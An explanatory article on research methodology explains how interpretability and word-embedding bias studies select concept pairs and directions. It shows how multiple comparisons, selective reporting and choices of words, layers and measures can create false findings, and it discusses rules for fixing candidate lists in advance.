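# How to choose concept pairs in interpretability studies without cherry-picking

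## What is a concept pair, and what do interpretability studies do with it?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks work internally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers it learns in training, often billions of them, rather than on rules a programmer writes. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers often study a network by looking inside it for a property that people can name, such as grammatical number or sentiment. They call such a property a concept.

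No study can cover every concept, so most examine a few. They often examine them in pairs, such as male and female or honesty and politeness, because a concept is easiest to identify when contrasted with another. A researcher who picks or reports the pairs that support a claim is cherry-picking, knowingly or not, and the result may then depend more on the choice of pairs than on the network.

### Activations and directions

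Many of these studies concern language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous ones. The numbers the layers produce for a given text are called activations. The model also stores an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary. After the last layer, it compares the final vector with these unembedding vectors and gives the tokens that match best the highest probability of coming next. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual length of these vectors at 1,024 to 16,384 numbers.

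A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the step from one point to another has a direction. If the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is nearly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", that step is a candidate for the network's representation of gender. Researchers call it a concept direction.

The idea that networks generally represent concepts in this way is called the "linear representation hypothesis", and it is still an open question. In the preprint *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also list counterexamples, such as models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, which no single direction captures. They conclude that a claim about a concept direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model,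 place in that model, definition of the concept and set of data.

Researchers can also find directions without naming a concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its first layer turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its second layer rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction, called an SAE feature. Researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. The best-known example is a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

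SAEs are far from perfect at rebuilding a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Automatic discovery also still involves human choices. Researchers choose the texts used to train the SAE, which affect the features it finds, and then choose which few of the millions of features to write about.

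### Two kinds of pair, and how to estimate a direction

In some studies, the two concepts are opposite ends of a single direction, such as the direction from male to female, and researchers test whether the network represents that contrast. In other studies, each concept has its own direction, and researchers compare the two. For example, they might compare the direction from male to female with the direction from French to Spanish to find out whether the network represents gender and language separately.

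Neither should be confused with an example pair, which is two words or prompts that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Example pairs are the raw material for estimating a direction. The standard recipe, which the preprint *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets out, is to subtract within each pair and average the results:

v = (1/n) × [(a₁⁺ − a₁⁻) + (a₂⁺ − a₂⁻) + … + (aₙ⁺ − aₙ⁻)]

Here n is the number of example pairs, aᵢ⁺ is the activation at one chosen layer for the member of pair i that has the property, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation for the member that lacks it. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with "king" at (2, 1), "queen" at (2, 4), "actor" at (5, 0) and "actress" at (6, 3). Subtracting "king" from "queen" gives (0, 3), and subtracting "actor" from "actress" gives (1, 3). The estimated direction is the average of these differences, (0.5, 3).

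Studies average over many pairs because no two words differ in only one respect. "Queen", for example, is also a rock band and a chess piece. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one pair of words can stand for several concepts at once. Averaging lets the accidental differences cancel, provided that they do not run through the whole set. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), another preprint, describes two alternatives to averaging, one that uses a single pair of prompts and one that takes the first principal component of the differences, which is roughly the line along which they spread out most.

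To compare two directions, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths, as the denominator does, leaves a value that depends only on their directions. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. If the direction for grammatical number in the toy example were (3, 0), its cosine similarity with the gender direction would be 1.5 / (3.04 × 3), or about 0.16, which is an angle of about 81 degrees.

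### Reading, steering and swapping

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations, which are its internal vectors. If the classifier is linear, its weights are a direction. A direction from averaged word pairs can also predict the concept. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) built a direction from French words and their Spanish translations, then applied it to random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. It separated the French passages from the Spanish ones, while the direction for gender did not. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but this evidence is correlational. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

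Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observing the output. Park and colleagues gave the model the words "Long live the", after which its most likely next word was "king". When they added the male-to-female direction, "queen" became the most likely, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. The relative probability of "King" and "king" hardly changed, so the intervention changed gender without affecting capitalisation. This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the activations and this changed the output, although a strong enough intervention may work through a mechanism that the network seldom uses on ordinary text. Braun's (2026) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also reviews evidence that steering does little for some behaviours and backfires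 on some inputs. In Braun's own tests on 36 datasets, steering was more reliable where the differences within the example pairs pointed in similar directions.

Activation patching means swapping activations between two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer or component locates the parts that handle the difference between the prompts. The researcher can replace a whole activation or only the part of it that lies along a concept direction.

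The direction of a swap determines what it tests. Putting an activation from the correct run into a run on the wrong prompt tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting a wrong activation into the correct run tests whether the original was necessary. The results can differ when the output needs two components together, because restoring only one won't bring the output back, but damaging either one will break it. The findings hold for the prompts in the experiment and may not hold for others.

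### 27 directions, 351 pairs

The experiment by Park and colleagues is large enough to show the arithmetic of choosing pairs and small enough to follow. They estimated directions for 27 concepts, most of them from a published set of word analogies, in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They used the unembedding vectors of single words in place of activations, but the averaging is the same. Each of the 27 is itself a contrast with two poles:

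| Concept | One example pair | Number of example pairs |
|---|---|---|
| male to female | actor, actress | 11 |
| singular noun to plural | album, albums | 63 |
| adjective to comparative | bad, worse | 19 |
| frequent word to infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 |
| pronoun to possessive | he, his | 4 |
| French to Spanish | année, año | 35 |

Each of the 27 directions can be compared with any of the other 26, which gives 27 × 26 = 702 combinations. This counts every pair twice, since comparing gender with plural is the same as comparing plural with gender, so there are 702 / 2 = 351 distinct pairs.

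Park and colleagues plotted all of them in one heat map. Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but there were blocks of higher values among the verb forms and among the languages. Some of those higher values follow from subtraction. The step from "adding" to "adds" equals the step from "add" to "adds" minus the step from "add" to "adding", so directions built from the same verbs must be related whatever the network has learned.

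Plural and comparative both involve the idea of "more", so a researcher might suspect that the network represents them in a related way. A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that the two concepts' directions are no more related than two directions drawn at random. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to a right angle. Their cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016.

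Suppose the researcher measures 0.04. Although this value is small, random directions would land at least that far from zero, on either side, only about once in a hundred draws. This probability, 0.01, is the p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the chance that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A significant result is a false positive if the two directions are unrelated. For a single unrelated pair that the researcher named in advance, this happens one time in twenty.

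Even when a test correctly rejects the null hypothesis, it shows only that the data don't fit that hypothesis. Word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, so two concept directions may point in similar directions for reasons unrelated to plurals or comparatives. Lee and colleagues raise the same problem for tests of linear representation in general, because the researcher has to assume what the vectors would look like if the structure were absent.

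### Where the researcher chooses

Before a figure such as 0.04 reaches a reader, the researcher has made at least six decisions.

- Which concepts to study, and how to define them. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. For "mine" and "yours" Lee and colleagues report 99 per cent, from the same network and the same board. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers who trace mechanisms have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes the work look easier than it is.
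- Which example pairs to use. Park and colleagues had to drop words that the model splits into several tokens, "princess" among them. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts and got measurably different directions for the same behaviour, though they steered about equally well. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a preprint on how models count letters, the patching experiments use only prompt pairs whose clean version scored more than 0.5 above the corrupted one. The rule is explicit and has a sensible purpose, but it is still a selection by result.
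- Which layer to look at. Studies of sentiment find the strongest effects in the middle layers and weaker ones towards the end.
- Which model. In LLaMA-2, ordinary cosine similarity put most unrelated concepts near a right angle. In Google's Gemma-2B it did not capture meaning at all, according to Park and colleagues.
- Which measure. Training does not settle this one. It is possible to stretch the word vectors, compensate in the activations, and have a model with identical outputs and different cosines. Park and colleagues therefore rescale the space first, shrinking the directions in which the vocabulary varies most. On the ordinary measure, word frequency looks related to many other concepts; after rescaling, much less so. The direction from English to French moves the other way and becomes related to two other language directions. Steering and patching have their own versions of the problem.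 *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a preprint, scores steering by the slope of the model's preference against the strength of the push, which is one option among several, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found patching results sensitive to details of method.
- Which results to print. To show that example pairs agree on a common direction, Park and colleagues put three concepts in the main figure, all successes. Their text names the one clear failure, the direction from a thing to its parts (bus, seats), and an appendix plots all 27. "Long live the" is likewise the tidy case: after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the same intervention brought "queen" only to second place, behind "woman", and that table too is in the appendix.

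## How can the choice of pairs create a false finding?

A p-value of 0.01 for a cosine similarity of 0.04 between the plural and comparative directions is valid only if the researcher chose that pair before seeing any results. If the researcher computed all 351 cosines and then picked one that stood out, the p-value doesn't measure how often chance would produce such a finding. Researchers can make this mistake without being dishonest, and often without noticing.

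### The best of 351

If none of the 27 concept directions is related to any other, testing all 351 pairs at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives 351 × 0.05 = 17.55 false positives on average. Each concept appears in 26 of the pairs, so the tests overlap, but the average is the same whether or not they are independent. A researcher who reported only the significant pairs could fill a table with 17 relationships, all of them false.

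A researcher who narrows the search to gender and compares it with each of the other 26 concepts can still expect 1.3 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74 per cent.

The most striking pair will also have a p-value far below 0.05. When the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the smallest of 351 averages 1/352, or about 0.003. The corresponding cosine depends on how many numbers each vector contains. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each vector has 2,304 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304 = 1/48, or about 0.021. A p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a cosine about three standard deviations from zero, so the largest of the 351 cosines will be about 0.06. A typical search through 351 unrelated pairs turns up a pair like this, but a reader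 who sees only that pair will think that chance would produce it three times in a thousand. In LLaMA-2, where each vector contains more numbers, three or four of the 351 unrelated pairs would reach the cosine of 0.04 from the plural and comparative example.

### How researchers arrive at the best pair

The best-documented cases come from word embeddings, an older technology that gives every word a single fixed vector, learned from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Researchers used to test these vectors with analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to X", they took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and looked for the nearest word, which was "queen". They soon used the same method to look for gender stereotypes. "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" became the title of a well-known 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

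Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, affects which analogies people try. In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot point out that people usually ask for the female counterpart of "doctor", often expecting a stereotype. Starting from "woman is to doctor" and asking for the male counterpart gives different results. Their clearest example is a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues, who meant to complete "black is to criminal as caucasian is to X" but swapped the two groups by mistake. They still found "police" among the top answers and reported it as evidence of bias against Black people, although they had actually found the opposite association. They corrected the error in later versions.

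Those later versions illustrate selective reporting, which means publishing the results that suit a claim and omitting the rest. An analogy query returns a ranked list of words, and a researcher can go down the list until they find one that suits the claim. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the six analogies in the third version, the reported words had average positions between 3 and 7,172. The paper did not make clear which search method produced the analogies, so the original ranks may have been better, but none of the three methods Nissim and colleagues tried put more than two of the six words in the top ten.

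Selective reporting is common in fields where researchers have asked about it. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67 per cent admitted to selective reporting and 54 per cent to "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known). A researcher who does this finds a pattern, thinks of an explanation and then presents it as a prediction.

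A false finding can arise even when the researcher runs only one test and reports it. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this problem in a 2013 manuscript, "The garden of forking paths". As Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) summarise the argument in the preprint *ForkSCOPE*, the p-value can be invalid because the researcher chose the test after seeing the data. Suppose a researcher plots the 351 cosines as a heat map and notices a bright square for plural and comparative. Both concepts involve the idea of "more", so the researcher tests that pair and gets a p-value of 0.01. If the bright square had been at gender and word frequency, the researcher would probably have thought of a reason to test that pair instead. The p-value is valid only if the researcher would have tested plural and comparative whatever the heat map looked like. But the researcher tested the brightest square, and with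 351 unrelated pairs that gives a p-value below 0.05 almost every time.

Technical settings can also change the result. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a second method for finding analogies, which considered only the 50,000 most frequent words and only pairs of words within a certain distance of each other. Nissim and colleagues used it to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X" with seven vocabulary sizes and five distance limits. Depending on the combination, the answer was "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "nurse_midwife" or "woman". The original settings gave "midwife", partly because they excluded "gynecologist", the 51,839th most frequent word. A researcher who tried a few settings and kept the one that seemed to work best could have reached very different conclusions about bias.

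Teams that analyse the same data can get very different results by making different reasonable choices. Balaji and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ran from 0.89, slightly lower odds for players of colour, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. Listing the choices in a methods section may not fully explain such differences. In a similar study from 2022, the choices that the organisers could identify explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation between results. Bertran and colleagues (2026) found a comparable spread among language models that analysed data, and the results also depended on the persona the researchers assigned to the model.

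### Different words, different answers

Some of the false findings in word embeddings came from the software. The standard analogy programs never return a word that is already in the query, so they could not answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". When Nissim and colleagues removed this rule, the standard method completed that analogy with "doctor" instead of "gynecologist", and completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". The rule also explained much of the method's apparent success. Without it, accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74 per cent to 21 per cent, usually because the program returned one of the words in the query. Nissim and colleagues argue that these analogies are poor evidence of bias in embeddings, though they cite other evidence that the bias exists.

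Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a more formal method in 2017, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It compares two groups of target words, such as words for science and words for art, with two groups of attribute words, such as male and female words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the male words − average cosine of w with the female words

The effect size is the difference between the two target groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the target words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that when each group contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, the most extreme values possible, however small the difference between the two words' scores. If those scores are s₁ and s₂, the difference is s₁ − s₂ and the standard deviation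 is |s₁ − s₂| / 2.

They then showed that the choice of words could reverse the result. "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman". Significance means less here than usual, because one target word on each side allows only two arrangements, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. The example is also contrived, since real studies use longer lists, which are harder to manipulate. But Ethayarajh and colleagues found another flaw that longer lists do not necessarily fix. The test can report a bias where there is none if one set of attribute words is more frequent than the other in the training text. "Man" and "woman" are about equally frequent, but "pleasant" and "unpleasant" may not be.

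The study closest to the question of concept pairs is *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020), by Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson. They took ten gendered word pairs from earlier research, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", "Mary" and "John", and "gal" and "guy". They used each pair on its own to classify 320 professions as leaning male or female. They then measured the agreement between the ten pairs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

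| Scoring rule | Agreement between the ten pairs (kappa) | Professions with the same lean for all ten | Changes of pair that moved the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the cosines with the two gendered words | 0.45 | about a quarter | 69% |
| Projection onto the difference between the two gendered words | 0.42 | about a quarter | 66% |
| Count of male- and female-leaning words among the 100 nearest | 0.29 | under 15% | 71% |

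The projection rule classified "surgeon" as male with the pair "she" and "he" but as female with "woman" and "man". Capitalization also affected the results: under the cosine rule, classifications made with "gal" and "guy" matched those made with "Gal" and "Guy" hardly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.03.

The ten pairs agreed more often than they would have by chance. If genders had been assigned at random, all ten would have agreed on only one profession in 512. The average cosine between their difference vectors was 0.5, which is very high for word embeddings but still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two directions that far apart can easily give the same word opposite genders. A researcher who uses one pair can therefore get the average tendency roughly right and still be wrong about a particular profession, such as "surgeon".

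Zhang and colleagues also measured how much unrelated differences vary. They drew 100,000 random sets of four words and compared the difference between two of the words with the difference between the other two. The cosines averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Their vectors had 300 numbers, so the formula for random directions gives a standard deviation of only 1/√300, or 0.058. If the cosines for 351 unrelated pairs varied as much as these did and followed a bell curve, about one in five would pass a test based on the formula, producing roughly 70 false positives instead of 17.6. This is a reason to compare a chosen pair with unrelated real words as well as with the formula.

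The choice of words still matters when the lists are longer. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of "seed words" from 18 highly cited papers on bias. Seven of the papers had reused sets from earlier research, and five had used words their authors picked by hand. Different sets for the same concept could give very different results. In vectors trained on reviews of history and biography books, the similarity between "female" and "unpleasant" varied widely depending on which set of female words they used, though the sets roughly agreed in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels. Some sets also represented their concepts poorly. For example, one set of Black surnames and one set of white surnames both included "Harris" and "Robinson".

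Four students at the University of Amsterdam later repeated the work without access to the original code and reproduced most of the results, including the variation between lists (Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, *[Re] Badder Seeds*, 2022). They also found that one result depended on the choice of texts. The original paper had shown, using only Wikipedia articles, that the more similar two sets of seed words were, the less well a single direction captured the difference between them. The same pattern appeared in New York Times articles, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in two collections of book reviews.

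Repeating an experiment will not necessarily reveal these problems. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 versions of each embedding that differed only in their random starting point. Most bias scores were consistent across versions and across related target words, such as different words for the arts, but different scoring rules generally disagreed. A researcher who retrains the model 32 times and gets the same answer has ruled out the random starting point as a source of error, but the answer may still depend on the word pair or the scoring rule.

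Some tests understate uncertainty even before anyone selects a result. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, simulated data that contained no bias and got scores similar to those in published studies. They blame averaging many cosines for each word and treating the averages as raw data, which hides much of the variation. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes that researchers had also not agreed on what evidence would justify trusting a bias measure.

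### Contrast prompts in language models

Not all of these problems affect concept directions in language models. The guaranteed effect size of 2 is specific to WEAT. The rule that excluded "doctor" has no direct equivalent, because a language model can output a word that is already in the prompt. However, a similar problem arises if a researcher records only the probabilities of two chosen words. In the "In a monarchy" example from Park and colleagues, comparing only "king" with "queen" would have shown a success, even though "woman" ranked first.

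The dependence on example pairs carries over, because the directions still come from differences within pairs. Park and colleagues had only four example pairs for the direction from pronouns to possessives, so one unusual pair could have a large effect. How the words are matched matters less than it did for some older methods. If a researcher averages the differences, matching "king" with "actress" and "actor" with "queen" gives exactly the same direction as the natural pairs. But the first principal component of the differences can change, and van der Togt and colleagues found that it no longer separated male from female words after they shuffled the pairs.

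Steering directions usually come from pairs of prompts, which can differ in many more ways than two words can. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, a preprint by Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), provides the most detailed recent evidence. It studied 20 concepts, such as "apathetic" and "humorous", in three language models. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions. Combining every pair with every question gave 500 differences to average.

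Some of the five pairs were outliers that pointed in a different direction from the rest. The clearest case was "hallucinating" in Gemma 2 2B, where two pairs were outliers in most layers. Leaving them out raised the steering score by about 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Those two pairs had been making the model's text incoherent when the steering was strong. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, the outliers for the same concept were not the same two pairs, and leaving them out lowered the score by 1.3 points in comparisons at equal settings.

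So nobody can tell from the prompts alone which ones are bad. But a researcher who drops prompt pairs until the steering improves is choosing pairs by their results, as in the garden of forking paths. Robertson and colleagues instead used a fixed procedure. They grouped the pairs by a similarity threshold and accepted the smaller set only if it passed a short trial. It passed for 6 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

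On average, the choice of prompt pair had a modest effect, accounting for 16 per cent of the variation in direction. The choice of question accounted for 42 per cent, and the particular combination of the two for the remaining 42 per cent. In a test on eight concepts, dropping the worst prompt pair lowered the steering score by only 0.7 points. In Braun's comparison, prompt format also made little difference to steering. However, GPT-5 wrote all five pairs from a single definition, so they may be more alike than pairs written by different researchers. The questions seem to deserve at least as much scrutiny as the prompt pairs, since a direction found with a narrow set of questions may work only for those questions.

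A direction can be precise enough for steering but too imprecise for comparing concepts. Two directions with a cosine of 0.99 will steer a model almost identically, yet their cosines with a third direction can differ by up to 0.14, more than twice the 0.06 that seemed notable among the 351 pairs. The difference will usually be much smaller, because it reaches that size only if the two directions differ along the third one. This could happen if the example pairs for one concept also varied in the other, such as if the plural nouns in a list were also rarer than the singular ones.

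Researchers have even more choice in the layer and steering strength. Robertson and colleagues allowed nine strengths at every layer, giving 243 combinations across the 27 layers they counted in Gemma 2 2B and 729 across the 81 in Llama 3.3 70B. In the Llama model, the best layer ranged from 5 to 45 depending on the concept. Many studies use the same layer for every concept, which can make a concept look impossible to steer when another layer would have worked. When Robertson and colleagues limited the search in Gemma 2 2B to the 15 layers that looked most promising, the score for a Golden Gate Bridge concept fell by 9 points because its best layers had been excluded. A researcher who compared that concept with another at a single layer could easily mistake the effect of the layer for a difference between the concepts.

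## Where should the list of candidate pairs come from?

A researcher can avoid picking the best of 351 pairs by fixing the list of candidates with a rule. The rule may use data, but it must not use the outcome the study will test. For example, a researcher testing whether concept directions are related to one another may keep only the concepts with at least ten example pairs, because counting example pairs doesn't require looking at any cosines. Keeping only the concepts that look bright in the heat map would invalidate every later p-value.

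Whether a selection rule uses the outcome depends on the claim. For their steering experiments, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write sentence openings such as "Long live the" and kept only those after which "king" was the most likely next word for the model being studied. This rule used only the model's output before steering, whereas the claim was about the change that steering caused. The 15 openings in their table could not be used to estimate how often the model predicts "king", because the rule removed every opening where it didn't.

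Human judgement is another safe basis for a filter. *BLiMP* (2019) is a test set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Its developers asked 20 people to judge five pairs of each type, and they rejected two types because the majority vote too often disagreed with the intended answer. The selection of the remaining 67 types therefore didn't depend on how any language model handles them.

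*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), a single-author preprint, is a less clear case. It compares 19 ways of combining the activations for a passage into a single vector. Agarwal chose the layer for each model using the score of the simplest method, plain averaging, so that the choice would not favour the eventual winner. But plain averaging was one of the 19 methods, so the chosen layer could still favour it and similar methods. Agarwal found that scores at different layers had rank correlations of at least 0.96. This is only partly reassuring, because the correlations were calculated across all combinations of concept and method. Large differences between easy and hard concepts could keep them high even if the order of the methods changed.

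### Test sets and dictionaries

The most convenient source is a list that other researchers made for another purpose, since they can't have tailored it to the new claim. Most of the 27 concepts in the running example come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of word pairs for testing word embeddings. The number is 22 according to the main text but 18 according to the appendix. The appendix lists ChatGPT-4 as the source of the word pairs for eight other concepts, and a separate data file as the source of the countries and capitals. Park and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing among the relations in BATS, so readers can't tell why they chose these. However, they kept the direction from a thing to its parts after it failed. Dropping it would have hidden the failure and reduced the 351 concept pairs to 325.

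The rule that both words in an example pair must be single tokens doesn't depend on the cosines, but it still affects which pairs are included, because LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens. Words that are single tokens tend to be short and common, and some concepts have few of them. Five of the 27 concepts have fewer than ten example pairs, including "able" to "unable" with five and "accept" to "acceptable" with six. The rule also can't remove words that are also pieces of other words. The French word "est" (east) is also the first token of "estuary" and "estrogen", and Park and colleagues say that such cases add a lot of noise.

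Other concepts could not have been on the list because no particular pair of words expresses them. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* gives truthfulness as an example. A result that holds for all 27 concepts is therefore weak evidence that it also holds for honesty or politeness.

Subtraction alone can make directions related, as it does for the verb forms. The 27 concepts include all six possible contrasts between "add", "adds", "adding" and "added", so many of these contrasts share a pole, meaning one side of the contrast. Judging by the concepts' names, 42 of the 351 pairs share a pole, with 30 among the verbs, 6 among the adjectives, 5 among the languages, and 1 between the two concepts that start from a thing. A researcher could increase the number of related pairs just by adding more verb forms.

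A dictionary can supply a much longer list. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". For each set, they collected all the words below it in the hierarchy and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised versions. They kept the set if at least 50 of these words were in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma model, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. These could form 457,446 pairs.

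Anyone who applies this rule to the same model should get the same list, so researchers have little room to favour particular pairs. The WordNet study plotted all 593 noun concepts, including the minority that did not fit its predictions, though other researchers have disputed what the geometric results mean.

WordNet has biases too. The minimum of 50 words favours broad categories with many common members. It also makes the list depend on the model's vocabulary. Gemma's has about 256,000 tokens, eight times as many as LLaMA-2's, so the same rule would probably give a shorter list for LLaMA-2. Many of the concepts overlap. For example, "dog" counts towards both "mammal" and "animal". And WordNet classifies the meanings of words, so it has no category for sarcastic or formal sentences.

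### Letting an algorithm choose

SAE features provide a list of concepts that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of which concepts matter, but they are hard to turn into pairs. Many have no natural opposite. Lee and colleagues point out that the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, doesn't fit the definition of a concept as a contrast between two poles. An SAE with 16 million features, like the one for GPT-4, also gives about 128 trillion possible pairs, so the researcher needs a second rule to shorten the list, such as taking a random sample. If that rule is vague, the researcher can still cherry-pick. Agarwal started instead with 17 named concepts and used SAEs to find the features that each concept's direction activated most strongly. This method is reproducible, but a person still has to choose the concepts.

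Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, provide an early example of an algorithm that chooses the comparisons itself. WEAT requires researchers to supply the groups of names and words. Swinger and colleagues argue that experts will miss groups they don't think of. An American researcher may not think to test for caste discrimination, for example. Their method, "unsupervised bias enumeration", takes a word embedding and a list of names, and returns the associations between them that are statistically significant. It has five steps:

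1. **Clean the names.** They used first names from the US Social Security Administration and removed those with another common meaning, such as "May" and "Virginia".
2. **Group the names.** A clustering algorithm, which puts vectors that are close together in the same group, divided the names into 12 groups. The groups reflected race, age and gender, although the algorithm had no information about any of these. One group consisted of Israeli names, which few researchers would have thought to define in advance.
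3. **Group the words.** The same algorithm divided the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food and occupations.
4. **Choose the words to test.** Within each category, the method assigned every word to the nearest group of names. For each group, it then picked the three words with the highest scores.
5. **Test the associations.** The method calculated a p-value for each group of names and its three words in each category.

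The score in the fourth step is:

score = (average vector of the group − average over all groups) · (vector of the word − average vector of its category)

Subtracting the two averages means a word scores highly only if it is closer to this group than to names in general, and closer to the group than other words in its category are.

The fourth step breaks the rule against using the outcome, because it picks words for their association with the names and then tests that association. An average category has about 469 words, or 39 for each group of names. The three highest-scoring words out of 39 would look associated with the group even in meaningless data.

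Swinger and colleagues dealt with this by building the selection into the test. They randomly rotated all the name vectors together, which kept the names in the same positions relative to each other but scrambled their relationship to the words. They did this 10,000 times, choosing the best three words again after each rotation and calculating their score. The p-value was essentially the share of rotations that scored at least as high as the original. The test therefore compares the original best three of 39 with the best three of 39 from each rotation. Researchers can use the outcome to make a selection if the test repeats the whole selection on data where the effect is absent.

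With 12 groups and 64 categories, there are up to 768 p-values, so Swinger and colleagues also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. The significant associations were often offensive. For example, in an embedding trained on Google News, one group of names was associated with "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported".

Significance shows only that an association is unlikely to be an accident of geometry, so Swinger and colleagues also showed American crowd workers the groups of names and asked which words society would stereotypically link to each group. The answers largely matched the algorithm's associations. However, this check covered only the 12 highest-scoring categories for each embedding, so it provides little evidence about the weaker associations.

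The method reduces human choices to a few settings, but researchers still choose the names and the numbers of groups, categories and words. These choices can bring back the blind spots the method was meant to avoid. Swinger and colleagues give Indian last names as an example of what an expert might overlook, but a list of American first names would also leave them out.

### Pairs written by language models

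Language models can write example pairs for concepts that no test set covers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) took grammatical pairs from an earlier dataset and had GPT-4o write about 1,000 pairs each for concepts such as category ("apple" and "fruit") and cause ("storm" and "flood"). It removed duplicates, entries with numbers or underscores, and phrases of more than two words. These filters don't depend on the study's results, but they check only the form of a pair, so a well-formed pair that expresses the wrong relation would pass.

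A list can also be accurate but narrow. For *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023), researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT for objects and their properties until they had 287,000 pairs, but only 109,000 remained after they removed duplicates. They found six errors in a sample of 500, but the list seemed less diverse than ConceptNet, an existing database of common-sense knowledge. Language models are much better now, but a low error rate doesn't show that a list covers its subject.

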